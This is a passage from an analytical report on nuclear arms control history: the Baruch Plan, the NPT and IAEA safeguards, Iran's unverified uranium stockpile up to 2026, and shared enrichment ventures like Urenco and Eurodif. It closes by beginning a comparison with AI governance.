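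The invented numbers from the first section show how this can rule out a deal. In that example, a 40% chance of detection was enough to remove the incentive to cheat, and each side gained 3 points by restraining instead of racing. Suppose each 10 percentage points of detection also reveals secrets worth half a point to the inspected side, whether or not it cheats. At 40%, each side loses 2 points' worth of secrets, so the agreement is still worth signing. If each 10 percentage points reveals secrets worth a full point, each side loses 4 points and would rather race. Lighter inspection would reveal fewer secrets but would not prevent cheating.

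The Soviet Union was probably closer to the second case. It had no bomb to deter an attack, and secrecy was one of the main protections for its bomb project. Inspectors could also have weakened the regime by opening up a closed society. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet territory, and Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

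The Acheson-Lilienthal design eased the trade-off in factories, because inspectors would no longer have to judge what each government intended to do with its own plants. But it depended on finding every important uranium deposit, which required giving the Authority's geologists a permanent right to return to any region. The consultants hoped to need less access as surveys ruled areas out. Even so, the most intrusive part of the plan would have come first, when the two governments had the least reason to trust each other.

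### The vote and the reasons for failure

The Commission voted on the American proposals at the end of December 1946. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe at one point place this vote in the Security Council, but the total of twelve votes fits the Commission, which then consisted of the Council's eleven members and Canada. No agreement could work without the Soviet Union, and observers understood the abstentions as an effective veto.

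The lopsided result also shows why the Soviet Union cared about its formal veto. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised its delegation, predicted that any international control body would probably be American in practice. With one dependable ally among the other eleven members, the Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes about where the Authority built its plants or whom it accused of cheating. It therefore had reason to want a veto to block years of unfriendly decisions, even though Wallace was right that a veto could not prevent a war.

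Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than were needed to produce it. One cause was insincerity, as by mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. They say most historians think Baruch preferred no deal to a compromise because he expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. They also mention a harsher view, which they attribute to the historian Shane Maddock, that Baruch designed the whole plan as a propaganda ploy.

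Stalin was no more committed to international control. He had given the Soviet bomb project his full support after Hiroshima, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

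American policymakers were also poorly informed. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up. Few people could challenge him, because his confidence rested partly on a secret American effort to buy up the world's uranium. Secrecy rules silenced scientists who expected a much shorter lead. Even Truman did not know how many bombs the country had. These mistakes probably made the United States less willing to bargain, because a twenty-year monopoly is worth much more than a four-year one.

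Better information in Washington would not have persuaded Stalin to let in inspectors, so Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer policymaking would have led to an agreement. The structural obstacles seem to explain more of the failure than muddled policymaking or insincerity does. Sincere negotiators would still have had to decide who moved first and how much the inspectors could see. It is also easier to be insincere about an agreement that looks unworkable.

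The historian Vladislav Zubok gives more weight to Stalin himself. He has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe treat this as a remote possibility, but they warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so nobody can be sure how far a different leader would have gone.

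They also suggest that a bargain would have been easier if the two countries had been equally strong, because each could then have given up the same things at the same time. Later events offer some support for this, since the superpowers did not sign their first agreement to limit strategic weapons until 1972, when their arsenals were much closer in size.

### What four years of monopoly were worth

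The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from the summer of 1945 until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Bush and Conant's forecast had been far more accurate than Groves's.

The American monopoly on the bomb brought little diplomatic power. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make Molotov more flexible. It did not, and Byrnes began to suspect the bomb was making negotiations harder. By December he was proposing international control instead. The United States did not persuade the Soviet Union to loosen its hold on Eastern Europe or open its territory to inspection.

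The monopoly also did not enable the United States to stop the Soviet Union from catching up. In December 1945 Groves claimed to control 97% of the world's uranium output, but he had underestimated the Soviets' ability to find their own. Soviet spies supplied information from inside the American project. An official American account of how the bomb was made also helped, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation.

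Several American generals wanted to use force before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism, called for the United States to threaten war. But the public was tired of fighting, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. American planners did not know where many of the targets were, and they had far fewer bombs than they thought. A plan from January 1946 assumed that 196 bombs would be available to attack 17 Soviet cities. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States had about 7 at the end of that year, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Officials who believed Groves also saw no reason to hurry.

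The bomb gave the United States some reassurance while it sent most of its soldiers home, because it seemed to offset the larger Soviet army. It is harder to say whether the bomb prevented an invasion of Western Europe, because the American military generally thought Moscow wanted to avoid war anyway.

After 1949 both countries expanded their arsenals quickly, from a combined total of more than 100 weapons that year to more than 10,000 by 1959. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. By then, international inspectors had begun to check civilian nuclear plants that remained in national hands. This arrangement was much closer to the one Barnard and colleagues had rejected than to the one they had proposed.

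## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency

On December 8, 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a plan to the UN General Assembly that was more modest than those of 1946. Governments with atomic material would give some of it to an international agency, which would distribute it for power stations, medicine and farming. Countries would keep their own mines and factories, and the United States and the Soviet Union would keep their bombs. The programme became known as Atoms for Peace.

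The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in Vienna in 1957. It promoted civil nuclear technology and checked that users of that technology were not making weapons. It never became the large bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described, because the United States and other suppliers preferred to deal with their customers directly.

Promoting civil nuclear technology made it harder to check that countries used it peacefully. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s on a promise of peaceful use, and India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements between countries and found that those receiving help were more likely to start weapons programmes later, especially if they faced a military threat. But the help also gave suppliers some influence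 over their customers and gave inspectors a reason to visit. *Going Nuclear?* (Backovsky and Bryson), which defends the IAEA as a model for AI governance, credits Eisenhower's decision with laying the groundwork for effective control, "whether by design or accident".

### The treaty's bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which American and Soviet diplomats largely drafted, opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

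| Article | Main terms |
|---|---|
| **I** | Weapon states must not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-weapon states make them |
| **II** | Non-weapon states must not make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| **III** | Non-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material; exporters supply them only under safeguards |
| **IV** | All members may use nuclear energy peacefully and should share technology for it |
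| **VI** | All members must negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm |
| **X** | A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests |

States without nuclear weapons renounce them immediately and let inspectors verify their compliance. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks, but Article VI, which contains that promise, sets no deadline and provides for no inspections.

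The bargain was much more favorable to industry than the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which proposed giving the dangerous plants to an international authority. Under the NPT, governments and companies could own reactors and fuel plants and profit from them, as long as inspectors could check the material. Some European governments later chose to share ownership of enrichment plants, but the treaty did not require it.

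National ownership also preserved the problem that had worried the consultants in 1946. A country can legally build an enrichment plant, learn to run it, and then leave the treaty with most of what it needs for a bomb.

### How inspectors follow nuclear material

Safeguards are the declarations, accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The system is built around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the quantities and conversion times below. Conversion time is how long a well-prepared country would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts.

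| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Usual goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days for metal; 1–3 weeks for compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days for metal; 1–3 weeks for compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

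Suppose a fuel factory stores 200 kg of plutonium as oxide powder in 100 cans of 2 kg each. The government sends the IAEA the factory's design and a record of every can. Inspectors seal the cans, install cameras and return regularly to compare the records with what is there.

The government would have to take four cans to get one significant quantity. It might replace them with dummies to keep the count right, falsify the records, or borrow plutonium from another site on the day of the inspection. If it used dummies and faked the seals, inspectors who measured 12 cans at random would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one dummy. Measuring 20 cans would raise the chance to 60%, and measuring 40 to 88%. Inspectors may not need to measure everything, since a 40% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating in the invented race in the first section.

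Inspectors' work becomes harder once the factory opens the cans. Powder collects in pipes and scrap, so inspectors must rely on measurements of weight and composition. Suppose 200 kg enters the process, the finished fuel contains 196 kg, and inspectors find 3 kg in equipment and scrap. The last kilogram is "material unaccounted for". If measurements have a typical error of 0.5% of the amount processed, a kilogram could easily be unaccounted for even if nobody had taken any. At a factory processing 4,000 kg a year, the same percentage error would be 20 kg, enough to hide two significant quantities. Inspectors at large plants therefore depend more on cameras and on checking that the equipment is running as the operator declared.

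Detection may also come too late. A well-prepared government could turn the powder from the four stolen cans into bomb parts within one to three weeks, before a monthly inspection found the theft. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* sets out the IAEA's own principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time, which the one-month goal does not quite meet. However, the one-to-three-week estimate assumes that the government has already built and tested everything else it needs, and it leaves out the time needed to move the plutonium and assemble the bomb.

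All this takes a fairly small staff. In 2023 inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is an average of about 38 inspectors in the field worldwide each day.

### Forecasts, failures and the Additional Protocol

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine countries have them now: the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

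The gap between the 20 nuclear states forecast and the nine that exist is weak evidence that the treaty worked, since the early forecasts mostly counted countries that could build a bomb, and many of those had never decided to build one. The cases where the treaty failed are more informative because they show which part of the system broke down.

In Iraq, detection failed. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites, but it was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at a site they knew well. The inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had given them much wider powers. Until then, safeguards had mainly checked whether a government's declarations were correct and had done little to find what was missing from them. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat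 1991 as a dividing line in the system's history.

The IAEA responded with a reform programme that led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that adopts the protocol tells the agency about more of its nuclear work, including uranium mining, research and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which may contain traces of secret work. If they find no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the agency can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require states to do so.

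Inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium in North Korea more than ten years before it tested a bomb, but other countries failed to stop the program. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not allow full inspections until 1992. Samples soon suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency asked to see two more sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 but collapsed in 2002, and North Korea withdrew from the treaty in January 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006. A war to stop the program would have put millions of South Koreans at risk, and sanctions and aid did not change the North Korean government's mind for long.

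### Iran and the missing uranium

Iran has been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970. The IAEA and Western governments say that it had an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003, Newsday reports, while Iran insists that its work has always been peaceful. Iran applied the Additional Protocol for some years without ratifying it, and stopped in February 2021. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the bombing on June 22.

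The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to the roughly 90% normally used in weapons. At 60%, that uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month, as it reminded Iran in July 2025 (IAEA, 2025). By November 2026, inspectors had been unable to verify the stockpile for 17 months.

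Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the board's November meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran has also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but inspectors have never seen it, and in June the agency did not know exactly where it was.

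The agency can still learn a little from satellite pictures, which showed regular traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium. But they could not show whether the uranium was still there. In its November report, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. The inspectors have lost track of the material, but this doesn't mean that Iran is building a bomb.

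The attacks have made the 1946 trade-off between transparency and security much more concrete. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings. It also reports that the US State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, an offer Iran said could tempt inspectors to spy. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, promised to try to protect confidential information.

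Iran's complaint is partly self-serving, because Iran was obstructing inspectors years before the first strikes. But an inspector who located the missing uranium today would also give Iran's enemies a target, and Grossi cannot promise that nobody will bomb it. He has suggested that inspectors return in small steps.

The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that a senior lawmaker said on November 23 that members of parliament had already drafted bills to leave.

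### Whether the treaty caused restraint

Most members of the treaty have never tried to build a bomb, but many would not have tried without the treaty either. If countries join because they have already decided against nuclear weapons, membership reflects their restraint rather than causing it. Sweden, for instance, gave up its weapons research in the 1960s while preparing to sign.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to separate the two explanations statistically. They estimated each country's willingness to join treaties from its record of joining ones other than the NPT. They then compared NPT members with non-members, adjusting for that willingness and for other influences on the decision to seek a bomb. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, which suggests that the treaty had an effect of its own.

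The method leaves some doubt. A government's general liking for treaties may be only weakly related to its private plans for a bomb. Only about 30 countries have ever seriously explored building one, and so few states stayed outside the treaty that a handful of unusual ones, such as India and Israel, strongly affect any comparison.

An earlier study, *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Jo and Gartzke, 2007), also found that treaty members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but found no sign that the treaty had reduced proliferation worldwide. Both findings could be true if the treaty mostly restrains countries with a mild interest in the bomb, while the most determined ones stay out or cheat.

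Alliances are a rival explanation. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, followed 154 countries from 1945 to 2000. Countries involved in serious military disputes were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and countries with a powerful ally were less likely to. West Germany and Japan could both have built a bomb, but they had American protection and much to lose by offending the United States.

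Pressure from the superpowers also mattered, because signing the treaty was not always enough. Taiwan joined in 1970 but still worked towards a bomb until the United States forced it to stop, first in the 1970s and again in 1988. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while still trying to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, and gave up the purchase under American pressure. Backovsky and Bryson accept that American strategy did much to prevent proliferation, but argue that it succeeded because it operated alongside an international institution that other countries regarded as legitimate.

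The most plausible reading of the evidence seems to be that the treaty and superpower pressure reinforced each other. The treaty gave Washington and Moscow a common rule to enforce on their own allies, so they did not have to make the case against each new programme from scratch. The agency's inspectors gave each superpower information that did not come from the other. The treaty also reassured countries that their neighbours were not seeking the bomb. Without the superpowers' alliances and threats, however, it would probably have restrained far fewer of the countries that were close to a bomb.

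### Five states with a privilege

India has refused to join the treaty partly because it permanently divides countries by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which Indian officials have called "nuclear apartheid". Inspections are unequal too. Non-weapon states must open all their peaceful nuclear material to safeguards, while the five weapon states choose which facilities to offer. As Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains, the weapon states can also withdraw material from safeguards under the terms of their agreements.

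The weapon states could once point to shrinking arsenals. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today, almost entirely through American and Russian cuts. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit these cuts to a series of agreements that the two countries negotiated outside the NPT.

The last of those agreements, New START, expired on February 5, 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic weapons, but inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Russia offered to respect the limits for one more year, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that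 the United States had not responded when the treaty ended. Trump instead called for a new and better treaty, and has said he wants China to be part of it.

A week later Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cites reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking, but describes both as poised to deploy more weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) says there were no active negotiations. In April, China told other NPT members that it had no interest in the broader talks the United States was proposing, and accused Washington of trying to shift responsibility for disarmament onto others.

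China was speaking at the treaty's Review Conference, which members normally hold every five years. The 2026 conference ended on May 22 without an agreed document, as did the 2015 and 2022 conferences. The immediate obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

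The five weapon states disagreed about much else, but Flatoff and Kimball found that they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deleted or weakened passages included a call for a successor to New START and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, giving up the chance to let it lapse if the weapon states did not disarm.

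Defenders of the treaty reply that countries have stayed in it despite all this. It has 191 parties by the UN's count, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined. The failed conferences did not cancel any member's obligations, and 130 states still sent diplomats to the latest one.

Countries may stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty even if they think the bargain is unfair, because leaving would alarm their neighbours and might bring sanctions or an attack. Many non-weapon states have joined a separate treaty, adopted in 2017, that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed it. Even a country that resents the five weapon states can be safer if its neighbours do not acquire a bomb, but this is a reason to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty only while those neighbours hold back too. Saudi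 Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible.

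## Shared ownership of uranium enrichment: Urenco and Eurodif

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 3.5% for most power stations or about 93% for weapons. The usual method is to spin uranium gas in a series of centrifuges. Each centrifuge pushes the heavier atoms outwards and leaves the gas near its centre slightly richer in uranium-235.

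A plant that makes reactor fuel can therefore make bomb material by putting the uranium gas through more machines. An expert group that reported to the IAEA (2005) estimated that enriching uranium to 3.5%, for reactor fuel, takes six-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and enriching it to 20% takes nine-tenths.

A bomb also requires very little of a commercial plant's capacity. By the standard formula, turning natural uranium into one significant quantity of weapons-grade material takes about 5,400 units of enrichment work, if the waste retains 0.3% uranium-235. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) puts the capacity of the European company Urenco at 16.9 million units a year, so one bomb's worth would have taken about 0.03% of its annual capacity.

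In the early 1970s two groups of countries decided to share enrichment plants instead of each building its own. They mainly wanted to limit costs and secure a supply of fuel. According to the IAEA's experts, neither group set out explicitly to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, although both ventures helped to do so.

### Urenco's three equal partners

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each been developing centrifuges. Each could have supplied its own power stations, but not at a competitive price. An enrichment plant on German soil would also have alarmed people only 25 years after the war, so the first German-owned capacity went into a joint plant in the Netherlands with an international staff.

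The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo on March 4, 1970, and it took effect in July 1971. The treaty gives each country the right to an equal interest, which its government can hold itself or assign to a company (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process*, 1971). The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and two German utilities, RWE and E.ON, share the remaining third.

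Under the treaty, the partners may not help a country without nuclear weapons get them, and the joint plants may not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the venture. It decides unanimously on secrecy, exports of equipment, changes of ownership and the location of major plants, and Urenco must follow its directives. Urenco's managers and shareholders make the commercial decisions. The IAEA's experts considered this division of responsibilities a good model for other joint ventures.

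In Germany, this arrangement separates income rights from some of the most important control rights. RWE and E.ON receive the dividends, but the German government has the veto on the Joint Committee and would keep it even if the utilities sold all their shares.

The partners found it harder to remain equal investors. They had planned to pay equally for every plant, wherever it was. By the mid-1970s they disagreed about when to build and how to sell the product, so the host country began paying two-thirds of the cost of a new plant, and later 90%. They also kept developing separate centrifuges because none of them wanted to write off the money it had already spent.

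In 1993 the partners reorganised Urenco as a single international business, with plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and centrifuge research in Germany. A partner can leave on a year's notice, but the experts thought that a departing country would struggle to make new centrifuges or rebuild its research. This dependence probably outweighed the right to leave and helped keep the partners together.

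In 2013 all three groups of owners were prepared to sell. Hibbs and Rengifo report that Urenco had nearly 30% of the world market and might have been worth about $15 billion. The Dutch government wanted the three governments to keep the power to veto future share sales, dismiss directors and take away shareholders' votes. The other owners and potential buyers warned that these conditions would make the shares unattractive. In July 2026 British, Dutch and German owners still held the three stakes.

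The treaty also leaves room for military work by Britain, the only partner with nuclear weapons. On June 29, 2026, Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help re-establish production of fuel for military reactors. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) explains that British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. The treaty bans Urenco from making this uranium for bombs but not for submarines, and it does not explicitly stop Britain from building a separate military plant with the shared technology.

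The Dutch foreign minister told parliament that Britain had reserved this possibility when the partners founded Urenco, and that the company was obliged to cooperate. Germany had made no public statement by July. The Panel expected the project to go ahead, but noted that the other governments could still try to use the company that makes the centrifuges to block their supply.

### The Khan theft and sealed machines

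Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in 1972 with FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. His work included translating secret German centrifuge documents. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that supplied the parts, and the country used them to build an enrichment plant. Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998.

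Hibbs and Rengifo trace secret nuclear programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran to Khan's theft. Iran's first centrifuges descended from a Urenco design, so the uranium that the IAEA can no longer account for comes from a programme that began with stolen European technology.

Iraq obtained Urenco technology too. German investigators suspected that two former employees of a German supplier to Urenco had passed on centrifuge know-how, according to a 1990 magazine report cited by Public Citizen, an American campaign group.

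In both cases, the suspected route was a supplier's staff rather than a shareholder. A joint venture gives more companies and people a reason to see the designs. Khan was able to read German documents in Amsterdam because the partners were working together. Secrets can also leak from a national project, as they did when Soviet spies worked inside the American bomb project.

Urenco later built plants abroad without teaching the host country how to make centrifuges. A 1992 agreement set the terms for bringing its technology into the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014), and a plant in New Mexico opened in 2010. The operator of such a "black box" plant receives and runs finished machines but does not learn how they work inside. Hibbs and Rengifo note a few exceptions, such as regulators who need some design information to judge whether a plant is safe.

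In 2006 the French company Areva became half-owner of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which took over Urenco's centrifuge designs and manufacturing. ETC supplies centrifuges to both Urenco and Areva, which compete to sell enrichment. The governments' treaty, *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2007), specifies that owning shares in ETC, directly or indirectly, does not give anyone access to classified information. France joined the three original governments on a new committee, which must agree unanimously before ETC's technology can go to another country.

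A host country can also keep secrets from the machines' owners. In the United States, some data from an enrichment plant is secret by law, even if a European company owns the plant. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012) sets out a procedure for any further American plants that use ETC's machines. The companies first describe the data they expect the plant to produce. An American citizen then compares the real data with that description before any of it leaves the country. The United States withholds any data from which the Europeans would learn something new.

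Sealing the centrifuges makes them harder to copy, but a host government could still seize the plant. It would then have working machines, though it might struggle to repair or replace them. The location of a plant therefore matters as much as who knows how to build one.

### Iran's share of Eurodif

France led the other venture, Eurodif, and kept much more control over it. Its single plant was in France and used gaseous diffusion, an older method that pumps uranium gas through porous barriers and consumes a lot of electricity. Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran helped pay for it.

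| | Urenco | Eurodif |
|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | Equal thirds for Britain, Germany and the Netherlands | Unequal shares, France the largest |
| **Plants** | One in each partner country, later one in the United States | One, in France |
| **Technology** | Partners shared it at first; ETC later took it over | France alone held it |
| **Uranium** | Mainly for sale to outside customers | Mainly for members, in proportion to their investment |
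| **Government control** | Three governments, each with a veto | French law and French management |

Iran held its stake through a company called Sofidif. According to a report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, France owned 28% of Eurodif, Italy 25%, Belgium and Spain 11% each, and Sofidif 25%. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif and France owned the rest, so Iran's indirect stake in Eurodif was 10% (40% of 25%).

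This structure favoured France. Its direct and indirect holdings gave it 43% of the profits, but it controlled 53% of the votes if Sofidif voted as its majority owner wished.

Iran also lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission for the plant. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* dates the loan to 1974, and MEES's *Franco-Iranian Loan Negotiations Pick Up* to 1975. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the uranium the plant enriched. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment.

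Iran never received any of the uranium, but Iran broke off the arrangement first. After the 1979 revolution, its new government cancelled the contract and stopped paying, because Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power. Iran then demanded its loan back with interest, and the French side argued that Iran owed money for the enrichment it had ordered and cancelled. *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021), the published report of a 1982 French court ruling, describes an attempt to freeze the loan repayments as security for damages.

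By 1991 Iran wanted nuclear power again. That July, its foreign minister was in Paris to complete a settlement. He asked for enriched uranium at the last moment, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. The French foreign minister did not sign. The two countries settled the financial dispute at the end of the year, but France refused to supply uranium, saying the contract had expired in 1990.

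Iran recovered $1.6 billion in principal and interest, and French companies received compensation, partly through an export insurer. American consumer prices had more than doubled since the loan, so the repayment bought less than the original $1 billion would have bought then.

Iran kept its shares in Sofidif, but under the 1991 agreements it had no access to the technology and no right to take uranium (French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2007). Its only remaining benefit was a share of the dividends, which France blocked in 2007 under United Nations sanctions.

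Iranian officials have used the episode to argue that Iran must enrich its own uranium because it cannot rely on foreign suppliers. It also gave them a reason to be cautious when Russia later offered a joint enrichment venture on Russian soil. But the 1991 refusal cannot explain why Iran first sought its own centrifuges, because Iran had already received centrifuge designs from Khan's network in 1987.

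Friendly investors had problems with Eurodif as well. Italy had agreed to take and pay for 23% of the plant's production, but its nuclear power programme grew more slowly than planned. Italy could not use that much and tried to change the terms. As Italy and Iran reduced their roles, France's share grew and the venture became less international.

The IAEA's experts thought Eurodif's design was better than Urenco's at preventing the spread of technology, but less attractive to investors who wanted a say. When Eurodif had to decide whether to replace diffusion with centrifuges, the foreign partners could vote on the general decision but had to trust France's confidential assessment of the technical risks. The diffusion plant stopped production in June 2012, according to World Nuclear News' *EU funding for French enrichment plant expansion*, and a centrifuge plant replaced it.

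### A fuel bank in Kazakhstan

A country might agree not to build its own enrichment plant if it could be sure of buying fuel. The normal market is usually enough, because several companies sell enrichment, but a supplier's government could cut off a customer in a political dispute. The IAEA's fuel bank offers some insurance against such a cutoff without giving anyone enrichment technology.

The bank is at a metal plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. It opened in 2017 and received its uranium in late 2019. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. The IAEA owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan, which has no enrichment plant of its own, provides the site. A country can buy from the bank if a political or other exceptional disruption has cut off its supply and it has no unresolved safeguards problem. The buyer pays the market price and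 does not have to give up its right to enrich uranium.

Donors contributed $150 million to create the bank and will earn no profit. The largest contribution, $50 million, came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, with money from the investor Warren Buffett. In 2005, the IAEA's experts had predicted that a bank would be a way to share costs, reasoning that the industry would already have built one if it were profitable.

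They also considered a cheaper alternative, a "virtual" bank in which suppliers would promise to keep uranium available. But worried customers would still rely on uranium held in the countries they trusted least. A real stockpile in Kazakhstan reduces this problem but does not remove it, because Kazakhstan is landlocked and shipments normally need permission to cross Russia or China.

The bank would also be little help to Iran, which could not meet the bank's safeguards condition today. Even an eligible country would need a company to make the fuel, because the bank stores uranium rather than finished fuel assemblies. Assemblies have to fit a particular type of reactor, and a manufacturer under the same political pressure as the original supplier might refuse to make them.

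## How far the comparison with nuclear technology holds

Researchers have been searching nuclear history for lessons about AI for at least a decade. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 of their works. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language texts that combined AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control", then followed up their references. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not examine any nuclear case or theory in enough depth.

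The works address four problems: how governments first tried to control a powerful new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and safety rules within a country. On the first, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the American bomb project that developers should not leave safety research until just before they build powerful AI, because secrets leak and rivals would be close behind. Domestic safety rules include nuclear liability law, which often makes a plant's operator responsible for accidents but caps what it has to pay. A similar cap for AI would protect investors, but someone else would have to bear the remaining losses.

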